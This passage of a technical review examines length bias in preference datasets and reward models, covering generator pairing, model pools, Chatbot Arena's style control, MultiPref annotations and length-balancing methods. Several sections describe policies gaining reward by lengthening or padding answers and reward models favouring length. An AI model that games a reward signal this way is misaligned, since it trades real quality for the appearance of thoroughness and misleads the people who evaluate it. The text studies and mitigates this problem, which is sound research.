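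That interpretation assumes the real difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses was the same in both datasets. The experiment didn't hold this difference constant, because the new responses came from different models. A 32B model and a 0.6B model differ greatly in ability, while a judge may have to choose between two good responses. The fixed pairs could have been easier to learn for that reason alone.

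The comparison with the judged dataset changes both the responses and the method of picking winners, so it cannot show which one mattered. In an earlier experiment, Geng and colleagues kept the Qwen 2.5 responses and changed only the labels. The average score was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels, close to the 63.4 with size labels. Better labels did not help there, which suggests that the responses may have mattered more in the later experiments too.

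On one set of test prompts, the model trained on data relabelled by GPT-4o wrote about 200 characters more than the one trained on size labels. Geng and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's bias towards long answers, though some of the extra length could also reflect correct judgements. Either way, replacing the size rule with a judge does not by itself make a model less wordy.

Both groups used a version of DPO that reduces the influence of length. It divides the score of each response by its number of tokens, n:

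(β / n) × log [ π(response) / π_ref(response) ].

In ordinary DPO, a small rise in the probability of every token adds up to a larger total in a longer response. Dividing by the number of tokens, n, removes this advantage by turning the total into an average. The policy can still learn wordy phrasing or learn to end its answers later, because those choices affect the probability of individual tokens. The experiments probably understate how much length would matter under ordinary DPO. They also provide little evidence about a separate reward model, which reads the whole response and can learn a weight on length directly.

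Establishing that a surface feature caused the poor results requires changing that feature and training again, as Geng and colleagues did with headings. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical on a large and varied dataset, where the relevant features differ between domains and nobody can list them in advance, so they tested the idea indirectly by adding generators.

### Adding more generators

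Their Proposition 2 predicts that this should help. If the two generators vary from pair to pair, and the selection of the winner depends only on the qualities that developers want, then

accuracy = ½ + ½ |average of (p_c − p_r) over all pairs|.

Gaps with opposite signs now cancel. The two models from before use lists in 70% and 40% of their responses. If a judge who ignores lists prefers the first model's response in 60% of comparisons, the average gap is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 = 6 percentage points, and lists predict the winner 53% of the time instead of 65%. The average gap is zero if the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool, but it stays above zero if, for instance, stronger models in the pool also write longer answers.

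Two generators are enough in this example because each sometimes produces the chosen response. Adding more generators helps less if strong models always supply the chosen response and weak models the rejected one. Traits specific to individual models then average out, but a trait that most of the strong models share still predicts the label.

The experiment used nine models and no judge. Size is a poor guide to quality across model families (Gemma2 2B outperforms Qwen1.5 4B, for example), so Curci and colleagues sorted the models by benchmark score into top, middle and bottom tiers of three each. For every prompt, they picked two tiers at random, drew a model from each, and marked the response from the higher tier as chosen.

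Only the middle-tier models appeared in both roles. Each combination of tiers supplies a third of the pairs, so the middle tier roughly cancels out, and the average gap between winners and losers is about two thirds of the gap between the top and bottom tiers. If top-tier models used lists in 70% of responses and bottom-tier models in 40%, lists would still predict the winner in about 60% of pairs. The design should therefore make the habits of single models much less predictive of the winner, but it should have much less effect on habits that go with model strength. Length could be one of these, and Curci and colleagues give no length figures for this dataset.

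Changes in average benchmark score, again in percentage points, were as follows.

| Trained model | Average fixed pair | Best fixed pair | Nine models, no judge | Original judged dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models did better with data from nine generators than with data from the average fixed pair. The exception was Mistral, which was also one of the nine generators, so its training data included some of its own responses. Mistral and Qwen1.5 4B both did better with the best fixed pair than with the nine generators.

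Most of the improvement came from IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or word count. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.11 points on it but lost 3.11 on grade-school math and 2.72 on one of the two coding benchmarks. Its average over the other six benchmarks fell by about 0.9 points, whereas the fixed pairs had raised it by about 0.2. Greater variety among generators seems to have helped these models follow instructions, but the evidence that it helped them reason or write code is weaker.

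### When a wider gap between models helps

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend making the difference in ability between the two generators as large as possible, which at first seems to conflict with the warning about fixed pairs. They studied long written-out solutions to mathematics problems. The rejected solution always came from s1-3B, and the chosen one came from progressively stronger models, up to Nemotron-49B. They trained an 8B model on these pairs.

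As the model that wrote the chosen responses got stronger, the trained model's scores rose steadily on science and coding tasks but changed little on mathematics. Even the weakest combination, with chosen responses from s1-7B and rejected ones from s1-3B, did about as well on mathematics as pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model.

A judge model also rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, one of which was how free it was of digressions, redundant calculations and wordy commentary. On this quality, the chosen solution's average lead over the one from s1-3B grew from 0.53 points with s1-7B to 1.34 with Nemotron-49B. Lee and colleagues rated this kind of padding rather than counting words, and a solution with less padding can still be longer if it contains more useful steps.

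In another experiment, they paired solutions from a single model and deliberately marked incorrect ones as chosen over correct ones. Training on these pairs still raised mathematics accuracy above its starting value of about 71.1%. Accuracy ended between 71.9% and 73.0% for all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions, so a gain of a point or so does not show that the labels taught the model to prefer correct answers.

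The two sets of results are compatible if a model's ability and its surface habits can change separately. Replacing Qwen3 4B with Qwen3 32B as the source of chosen responses greatly widened the size gap between the two models, but the chosen response was still longer in about 81.5% of pairs. Four of the five models that Curci and colleagues trained on both model pairings scored higher with the 32B model's responses, mostly by less than a point. Lee and colleagues also found that the 5,000 pairs with the largest rated differences in quality worked about as well as all 16,500. Selecting pairs this way relies on ratings of each response rather than the size of the model that wrote it, but it again requires a judge, whose ratings may be biased towards longer responses.

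## Pairs from a pool of many models

In a pool design, the responses come from several models, or from successive versions of one model in training, and a person or a judge model chooses the better response in each pair. No model is guaranteed to supply the chosen response, so a trait of one model's writing can appear in either chosen or rejected responses. Length still predicts which response is chosen if the models that win most often also produce the longest responses.

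### How four datasets chose their generators

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of responses from a pool of 17 models, rated by GPT-4. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), ten belonged to the LLaMA series and ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and four came from elsewhere. For each of 63,967 prompts, the researchers drew four different models at random. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as being truthful, to make the responses more varied. They then gave GPT-4 all four responses at once, and it rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

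Cui and colleagues mixed model sizes within families to keep writing style from becoming a sign of quality. With the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA 2 all in the pool, the family's style appears in both good and bad responses. This works for habits that a family shares at every size, but not for habits that grow with size. If the 70B version of each family writes more than the 7B version, mixing sizes brings a length confound into the pool. Ratings did follow capability, with the GPT models highest in every respect and larger models generally above smaller ones. The four responses always came from four different models, so every pair compares two different models.

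It is harder to tell whether the higher-rated models also wrote more. Cui and colleagues chart each model's average ratings, but their dataset statistics give only one average length, 305 tokens, for all responses. Nobody seems to have published each model's mean length alongside its mean rating for UltraFeedback or for the three datasets below. The nearest evidence is from *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), which uses a similar pool for programming tasks. It compares the best and worst response to each prompt and finds the best ones slightly longer. It argues that the wide range of lengths in both groups helps prevent a bias towards verbosity. A wide range is not enough to prevent that bias, because the best response can still be the longer one in most pairs even when the two groups' lengths overlap almost completely.

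Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) came from successive stages of one project rather than a wide mix of models. Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and compared two replies at each turn. The first replies came from an early 52-billion-parameter model. Later ones were those a reward model had ranked highest among several samples, and the last came from models trained with reinforcement learning, often several versions at once. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta drew the two responses to each prompt from different variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. It collected preferences in weekly batches and used newer versions as they became available.

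In both designs, better generators may also write longer replies, but this only matters in pairs that cross versions. If two replies come from the same version, any growth in length between versions affects both equally. If one comes from a newer version, it will probably be better and may well be longer, since reinforcement learning against a reward model often lengthens outputs. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to favour length, which makes the next version's replies longer still and widens the length gap when they are paired with an older version's. Temperature could affect length in either direction, because a very random sample may ramble or break off early.

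MultiPref has 10,461 pairs for 5,323 prompts. Four people judged each pair, and *ResponseRank* (2025) describes two as experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two as ordinary crowdworkers. Whether the stronger models could also be the ones that write longer responses depends on which models are in the pool. The studies of MultiPref discussed below don't answer this question, because they group votes by annotator or by how much the annotators agreed, not by which model wrote each response.

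### Separating models from length in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. Its operators fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes to get one score per model. In August 2024 they added style control, a version of the ranking that takes length and formatting into account. With length alone, the formula in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) becomes

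P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz).

Here β_A and β_B are the scores of the two models, z measures how much longer A's response is, and γ is the length coefficient. The measure z starts from the difference in tokens divided by the sum,

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then normalizes. Dividing by the sum makes the measure relative. A response of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases.

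The length coefficient was 0.267 when the regression controlled for length alone and 0.249 when it also controlled for lists, headers and bold text. The coefficients for those three features ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, a length lead of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57% between two equally strong models. The next table shows how the overall ranks of some models changed.

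| Model | No control | Length controlled | Length and formatting controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

In a separate ranking for hard prompts, controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 12th.

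The model scores determine what γ can measure. If one model is better than its rivals and always writes 100 words more, its score β absorbs the whole advantage, because a constant length difference can't be separated from the model's identity. The regression can estimate γ only by comparing how a model does when its response is longer than usual, relative to its opponent's, with how it does when the response is shorter than usual. The model scores therefore absorb the between-model association, but only approximately here, because a relative difference in length doesn't separate exactly into one part for each model.

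What remains in γ is a sum of two things:

γ = raters' taste for length + the link between length and real quality within a model.

In the earlier example, two models average 300 and 200 words. With an accurate rater and no model terms, 100 extra words go with 1.10 points of quality in random draws from both models. Adding model terms lowers the figure to 0.20, the within-model association, which isn't zero even though this rater has no preference for length. The correction also takes 0.20 points from the model with longer responses, so it leads by 1.8 points instead of its true 2. The opposite error can occur if raters prefer length but a model's longer responses tend to be its worse ones. The two effects can then cancel, leaving a length coefficient of zero despite the raters' preference.

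LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and may have unobserved confounders. For example, responses with step-by-step reasoning may be both longer and more often correct. LMSYS planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly. Arena later extended the analysis to control for the sentiment of responses and gave the same warning about unobserved confounders.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had earlier made a similar correction for an automatic judge. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model compares each tested model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. The paper fits a regression to this judge's preferences and predicts what they would be if both responses had the same length. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models through human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement suggests that the judge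 gave length more weight than the human voters did. It can't show that the voters gave length the right weight, because the Arena ranking served as the standard.

A reward model trained on Arena votes has no model terms, so it can learn all of the association between length and votes across models that style control excludes from γ. It may therefore give length a large weight even when γ is modest. Dataset builders could estimate how much this association changes the length coefficient by fitting the regression with and without the model terms. LMSYS reports coefficients only from regressions that include them.

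### When one response in MultiPref is much longer

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured how often MultiPref's annotators preferred the longer response when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The lengths differed by that much in 58.7% of the judgments that weren't ties, and annotators preferred the longer response in 73% of those.

Changing the threshold made little difference:

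| Longer response has at least | Share of untied judgments | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the words | 73% | about 71% |
| 1.5 times | 58.7% | 73% |
| 2 times | 40% | about 74% |
| 3 times | 21% | about 74% |

If the longer response wins half of the remaining comparisons, the first row implies a length-rule accuracy of about 66% for the whole dataset, higher than in any of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined. The preference for the longer response also levels off as the length ratio grows. Annotators who simply gave credit for each extra word, or for each doubling, should have favoured the longer response more strongly at three times the length than at one and a half. The levelling-off would make sense if the shorter response in many of these pairs had a particular fault, such as refusing the request or leaving out the explanation, that is equally bad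 however long the other response is. It would also make sense if annotators lose patience with long answers.

These votes mix taste and quality even more than the Arena coefficient does, because the calculation does not hold the generators fixed. The 2.7 to 1 ratio can include annotators' liking for length, better content in a model's longer responses, and better models that write more. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone cannot separate a taste that all annotators share from real quality that comes with length. Suppose that, in pairs of otherwise equal responses, one annotator favours the longer response with log-odds of 1.4 and another with log-odds of 0.6. Length might add no quality, in which case their tastes are 1.4 and 0.6, or it might add 1.0, in which case their tastes are 0.4 and −0.4. The expected votes are the same in both cases, so collecting more would not help researchers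 tell them apart. Researchers can learn only the difference between the two tastes, 0.8. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes the more general point that preference data cannot fully determine whether a feature such as length is spurious.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators disagreed substantively on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. In a sample of these pairs, the researchers identified verbosity as a cause in 38% of cases, more often than any other. In one pair, annotators compared responses of 356 and 53 words to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Such disagreement is evidence that votes partly reflect personal taste about length. It doesn't show how strongly annotators favor longer or shorter responses on average, the preference that a reward model trained on everyone's votes would learn.

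Training with DPO on these votes lengthened outputs, whatever the reason longer responses won. In the experiments by Ferrara and colleagues, the average response of a 0.5B model grew from 289 to 385 tokens, and that of an 8B model from 310 to 378. Their own method adds a separate term for annotators' bias towards the longer response, which the policy doesn't inherit, and it removed about half of the increase. The term settled between 0.69 and 0.81 in log-odds, below the 0.99 that would count every win of the longer response as bias. The votes alone don't determine how much of the longer response's advantage is bias, so the term's value can't be read as a measurement of annotators' taste for length. According to Ferrara and colleagues, the split depends on the starting model and on how fast the bias term and the policy learn.

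### What a larger pool averages out

Curci and colleagues' result on pooling implies that a pool of models can cancel habits unrelated to a model's strength. But a small pool can link strength and length by chance. With two models, the correlation between their mean quality and mean length is always +1 or −1. If strength and length are unrelated across models, and the models are independent draws, the chance correlation has a typical size of 1/√(K − 1) for a pool of K models, which is 0.25 for 17 models and 0.19 for 30. Models from one family aren't independent, so UltraFeedback, with ten of its 17 models from the LLaMA series, probably cancels these habits less than 17 independent models would.

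Even in a large pool, a habit of a single model can predict which response is chosen if that model nearly always wins. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of UltraFeedback's pairing rule in which a judge rates responses from four randomly drawn models. The best becomes the chosen response, and a random one of the other three becomes the rejected one. A given model is among the four for 4 of every 17 prompts. If it always wins and has a habit no other model shares, the habit appears in 23.5% of chosen responses and in no rejected ones. Picking the response with the habit, and guessing when neither has it, would then identify the chosen response ½ + ½ × 0.235 = 62% of the time. Using every pair among the four responses, as Cui and colleagues did for their own reward model, would lower this to 56%. Real pools are less one-sided. In CodeUltraFeedback,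 GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average scores, yet another model's response came first for 73% of prompts, though this may partly be because neither of the two was drawn for some prompts.

If better models do tend to write more, a larger pool won't remove the tendency. Suppose the correlation between strength and length is 0.5 among all the models that a designer might include. A pool of two could show a correlation of +1 or −1, but a pool of 30 will usually show something near 0.5. An accurate judge will tend to prefer the stronger models' responses, so the labels will tend to favor longer ones.

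The evidence is mixed on how strongly a model's capability is linked to the length of its responses. The larger model usually wrote the longer response in the Qwen3 and Gemma2 pairs that Curci and colleagues built, but not in their OLMo2 pairs. Chatbot Arena rankings suggest that the link does not always hold among strong models. When the length coefficient γ is positive, controlling for length lowers the scores of models whose responses run longer than their opponents'. Two of the models that lost places under this control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, were the small versions of their families, while the May 2024 version of the full GPT-4o rose from 5th to 3rd. A pool limited to the top of the 2024 leaderboard might therefore have had a weak or even reversed link. UltraFeedback's pool runs from GPT-4 down to much weaker models such as Alpaca 7B, so its link could be quite different.

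The pairing rule can strengthen an existing link between quality and length in the pairs. Suppose quality and length are normally distributed across the responses to a prompt, with a correlation of 0.3, and the judge is accurate. The better response is longer in about 60% of random pairs. Pairing the best of four responses with a random one of the other three raises this to about 62%. Pairing the best of 30 with the worst of 30 raises it to about 82%, because the average gap in quality is 3.6 times as large as in random pairs and the expected gap in length grows with it.

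Some newer methods deliberately pair responses that differ widely in quality. Melikidze and colleagues generated responses with 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and tested several rules for choosing pairs, including best against worst. They also proposed two methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, that use a reward model's predictions to find two responses likely to differ greatly in quality, so that a judge needs to compare only those two. The resulting datasets matched or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the labelled data, so wide gaps are useful. But the reward model that selects each batch was trained on earlier batches. If it has started to favour length, it will tend to pair long responses with short ones, and where the longer response is better, the judge will correctly confirm the model's prediction.

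Designers who want the pool to remove the correlation between length and quality have to choose models by response length as well as by strength, for example by including weak models that write long responses and strong models that write short ones. Mixing model sizes and families, as UltraFeedback does, removes the correlation only if length and strength happen to be unrelated in the models chosen. To check this, designers need each model's mean response length on the dataset's prompts, preferably for each kind of prompt, since a model that writes short answers in mathematics may write long ones when giving advice.

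## Balancing lengths in existing preference datasets

A developer using an existing preference dataset can't choose its generators but can drop pairs to balance the lengths. Singhal and colleagues ran the first full test of length balancing. They trained reward models on three datasets, balanced each dataset, trained again, and used the resulting reward models for reinforcement learning. All their models started from Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta.

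### Three datasets in which longer responses win

The first dataset, WebGPT, contains answers to open-ended questions, labeled by human annotators. The second pairs answers to technical questions on the Stack Exchange forums, labeled by upvotes. The third, RLCD, contains conversations. Its makers took instructions from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and had a model respond to each one twice, with one of the two prompts altered to produce a worse response, for example by adding a request for unhelpful output.

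RLCD comes closest to a pure length confound, because its labels depend only on which prompt produced each response. The longer response still wins 63.1% of the time, presumably because a model asked to be unhelpful tends to write less. In the other two datasets, the link between length and winning may also come from the preferences of annotators and forum readers.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
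|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 18,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Length-rule accuracy | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Policy's average length before training, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from comparing responses of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the policy's responses from before and after reinforcement learning into bins 20 tokens wide. They measured how much the average reward rose within each bin, then averaged these gains, giving more weight to bins with more responses. On WebGPT, the total reward rose by 0.82 points, but the average gain within bins was only 0.02. Nearly all the improvement came from the policy writing longer responses, which the reward model already scored higher before reinforcement learning.

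The 98% of the gain on WebGPT was not necessarily padding. If longer answers contain more facts, the reward for moving up a bin is partly for those facts, but the method attributes all of it to length. The comparison also rests on a small overlap for WebGPT and Stack Exchange, where the two sets of responses had few lengths in common. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated it with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept lengths closer together. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack Exchange's share was high partly because its starting model already wrote close to the maximum length and had little room to gain reward by writing more.

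### What balancing changed

To balance a dataset, Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much longer or shorter the chosen response was than the rejected one, in bins of 10 tokens. They then removed pairs from the larger of each two opposite bins until the two were equal. For example, if the chosen response is about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, this method removes 100 of the 300.

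They measured how much a reward model relied on length by having one language model generate eight responses to each prompt, then correlating the responses' lengths with their rewards. Balancing lowered the average correlation from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack Exchange. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

The RLCD result has at least two possible explanations. The reward model may have learned to recognise substance, because the helpful prompt produces responses that address the request and the unhelpful one produces responses that avoid it. Among new responses averaging about 60 tokens, those with more substance will usually be longer, so reward would rise with length even if the model gave length itself no weight. Alternatively, the model may still reward length itself, having learned to do so from the correlation between length gaps and quality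 gaps that remains after balancing. Distinguishing these explanations would require padding responses without adding content and checking whether their scores rise.

Accuracy on held-out pairs fell on all three datasets, from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, from 70% to 61.9% on Stack Exchange, and from 80% to 73.1% on RLCD. The WebGPT test set has about 1,600 pairs, so 52.6% is only about two standard errors above chance, and it is lower than the accuracy of always picking the longer answer.

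Reinforcement learning gave a more favorable result on Stack Exchange. The policy trained against the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 under standard training, but automated judges built on OpenAI models preferred it to the standard policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the balanced policy averaged 82 tokens instead of 94 and won only 44% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues give no such result for WebGPT. They also tried several changes to reinforcement learning itself, such as a penalty on length and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Where training worked, the resulting policies won between 41% and 49% of comparisons with the standard one.

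The balanced policy's success on Stack Exchange shows that a reward model can lose eight points of test accuracy and still train a better policy, because the test pairs have the same length skew as the training pairs, but a policy's responses may not. The 57% may overstate the improvement, however. The experiment capped responses at 256 tokens, and the standard policy's responses averaged 257, so nearly all of them reached the limit. Some of the published examples break off mid-sentence. The shorter policy could have won some comparisons just because it finished its answers.

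These judges are also poor at separating content from length. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|,

which depends on nothing but how close a response comes to a chosen length. Policies trained this way beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned rewards. The judges weren't simply counting words, however. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight responses from the starting model, it won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model rules out repetitive text, so that a policy rewarded for length has to lengthen its answers by describing more.

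### Where the accuracy went

The fall in accuracy has three possible causes. A reward model trained on balanced data can no longer use length, which helped predict the preferred response, and it has fewer pairs to learn from. Balancing may also have damaged what the model learned about content.

The number of pairs lost has a lower limit. Balancing has to remove at least the surplus of longer winners over shorter ones, and as a share of the dataset this surplus is

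2 × length-rule accuracy − 1.

That gives 11% of the pairs for WebGPT, 19% for Stack Exchange and 26% for RLCD. Balancing requires removing more pairs if longer responses win too often at some length gaps and too rarely at others.

A rough calculation also shows how much length contributed to accuracy. It treats length and everything else the reward model can detect as two independent, normally distributed signals. A signal of strength s predicts the preferred response with probability Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and two signals together predict it with probability Φ(√(s₁² + s₂²)). On WebGPT, the standard reward model's 61.5% accuracy corresponds to s = 0.29 and the length rule's 55.7% to s = 0.14. Removing length leaves √(0.29² − 0.14²) = 0.25, or about 60% accuracy. If length overlaps with the other signals, removing it should usually reduce accuracy even less.

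The closest evidence on the effect of a smaller dataset comes from another experiment by Singhal and colleagues. They trained a reward model on about half of each dataset, keeping pairs that an earlier reward model had scored with low confidence. The table compares accuracy on the held-out pairs.

| | Standard training | Estimate without length | About half the pairs | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
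| WebGPT | 61.5% | 60.0% | 58.8% | 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange | 70.0% | 67.9% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT and RLCD, dropping half the data led to a loss of less than 3 points, while balancing led to a loss of 7 to 9 points and probably dropped fewer pairs. A smaller dataset therefore explains only part of the loss from balancing. On Stack Exchange, halving the data led to a larger loss than balancing did, so dataset size could matter there. But the half wasn't a random sample, so some of that loss may come from which pairs it left out. A random subset of the same size as the balanced dataset would have been a better control.

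The remaining loss may occur because balancing removes pairs in which the longer response won. In many of these pairs, the longer response was probably also the more complete one, so removing them leaves the reward model with less evidence that more complete answers are better. Balancing can also push the length weight below zero, as explained earlier, which would lower accuracy on a test set where longer responses still win more often.

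A later experiment suggests that balancing WebGPT doesn't have to reduce accuracy by 9 points. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, balanced the dataset in the same way but started from Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained on conversations shared by users. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. Both experiments should have used about the same number of pairs, so the difference between a 3-point and a 9-point loss probably comes from the starting model or training details. The loss with Vicuna-7B is also much closer to the one or two points that length information contributed.

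### Why confident predictions follow length

Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through five passes of training to see how a length preference forms. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's and averaged the difference over every pass but the first. They then grouped the pairs by this average and computed length-rule accuracy within each group.

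The accuracy of always picking the longer response rose steadily with how far the reward model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. It was high where the model was confidently right and low where the model was confidently wrong, so the model's confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly follow length.

This fits the earlier calculation, in which the length weight grows as the reward model's estimate of quality gets worse. WebGPT has the weakest length rule of the three datasets, yet its reward model was the least accurate and had the highest correlation with length. RLCD fits less well. Its reward model was the most accurate, and its correlation with length was almost as high, but it also has the strongest length rule. Three datasets are too few to separate the effect of the reward model's accuracy from that of the length rule's strength, but they do show that a length-rule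 accuracy close to 50% does not guarantee that a reward model will mostly ignore length.

Singhal and colleagues suspected that reward models were learning the length rule from a small set of easy pairs, and that removing those pairs would weaken it. Reward models trained on half the data had length correlations of 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD, not far below the original 0.72 and 0.67, although the correlation on Stack Exchange fell from 0.55 to 0.31. On WebGPT and RLCD, therefore, the rule did not come only from pairs that this method could identify. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the smaller original, so model size was probably not the main obstacle. Adding pairs whose rejected response belongs to a different prompt, a method discussed later, reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy.

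### When the longer response should win

Bu and colleagues also examined which pairs a reward model gets wrong after balancing. They divided the WebGPT pairs into those where the chosen response is longer and those where it is not. The table shows the reward model's error rate on each group and the correlation between reward and length.

| | Wrong when the longer response won | Wrong when the shorter response won | Correlation with length |
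|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19% | 64% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 44% | 37% | −0.11 |
| Separate quality score (Odin) | 45% | 39% | −0.07 |
| Prompt-dependent length | 30% | 47% | −0.02 |

The standard reward model did worse than chance on pairs where the shorter response had won. Balancing almost halved these errors but more than doubled the errors on pairs where the longer response had won. The balanced model now does better on the first group than on the second, which suggests that balancing overcorrected and left a mild preference for brevity. Odin, an earlier method, keeps the original data but trains separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score. It had nearly the same pattern of errors as the balanced model.

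Bu and colleagues call the two groups length-sensitive and length-neutral queries, and treat the extra errors on pairs where the longer response won as a drawback of balancing. They argue that some prompts call for detail while others, such as a question about what makes garlic taste spicy, need only a direct answer. However, they assigned pairs to the groups by which response won, not by what the prompt needed. If an annotator picked a padded answer because it looked thorough, the pair counts as length-sensitive, and a reward model that scores the shorter answer higher may be right. The 44% therefore includes both real mistakes and cases where the shorter answer deserved the higher score.

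The direction of the change is clearer in the policy results. Before reinforcement learning, the model's responses averaged 198 tokens. The average rose to 261 in the policy trained with the standard reward model and fell to 125 in the one trained with the balanced reward model. GPT-4o preferred the standard policy in 45% of comparisons and the balanced policy in 25%, and called 30% ties. On prompts where the longer response had been the recorded winner, the balanced policy lost 56% of comparisons and won 20%. On the other prompts, it lost 34% and won 30%. GPT-4o may favor longer responses, as the annotators did, but the balanced policy's responses were much shorter than the original model's, so they may have lost useful content too.

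Balancing reduced accuracy by different amounts across datasets and models. In Bu and colleagues' out-of-domain tests, it lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 54.2% on Stack Exchange, but only from 63.4% to 63.3% on part of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, where it also halved the correlation with length. On WebGPT, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with Llama 3 8B as the starting model and by 5.7 points with Vicuna-13B. In preliminary experiments with some combinations of model and data, the model never learned to gain reward through length, so balancing would have little to correct in those cases.

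Bu and colleagues' own method lets the importance of length depend on the prompt:

r(prompt, response) = q(prompt, response) + w(prompt) × l(prompt, response).

Here q is a quality score, l a length score and w a weight that the network computes from the prompt alone. All three come from small extra layers on the same language model. Training rewards correlation between l and the number of tokens, and penalises any correlation, positive or negative, between q and that number. A further term keeps the layers for q and l from using the same features. If w is large for a request to explain black holes in detail and near zero for a request for a date, two responses that differ only in length get different scores for the first prompt and nearly equal scores for the second.

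This reward model reached 63.2% accuracy on WebGPT, one point above standard training. The policy trained with it averaged 228 tokens per response. It won 37% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 28%. But with the two other starting models, the method was slightly less accurate than standard training, and on Stack Exchange it was nearly 2 points less accurate. It still did better than balancing in all of these tests.

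To check whether the weight follows human preferences, Bu and colleagues took questions from four online forums, including ones on cooking and legal advice. They lengthened the chosen response and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and compared the reward model's accuracy in the two cases. The difference was larger in forums where human ratings were more closely tied to length, whereas Odin's difference stayed low. But the method learns w from the same labels as everything else. If annotators on one forum simply like long answers, or the better writers there write more, w will rise just as it would for questions that need detail. A policy can still earn reward by padding its answers to that forum's questions.

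### How a correction goes too far

A developer can also weight each pair in the loss, rather than keep or drop it, and lower the weight as the chosen response gets longer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tested a strong version of this in *Patterning in Practice* as a baseline for a more elaborate method. They trained a reward model, starting from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 pairs from the widely used Skywork preference collection.

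They evaluated it on RM-Bench, which presents a correct and an incorrect response in three styles each: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the longer or more heavily formatted style in the Easy comparisons, the incorrect response has it in the Hard comparisons, and the styles match in the Normal comparisons. A reward model that judged content alone would be about equally accurate on all three. They also tested general accuracy on RewardBench 2.

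| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted data | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |

Weighting by length alone raised Hard accuracy by 30 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 41. The reward model was still not neutral about style, since it now did better when the correct response was the plainer one and slightly worse than chance when the correct response was longer or more formatted. Its scores also fell by 3.3 points on Normal comparisons, where style can't help, and by 9.4 on RewardBench 2, which suggests that it became worse at judging content too.

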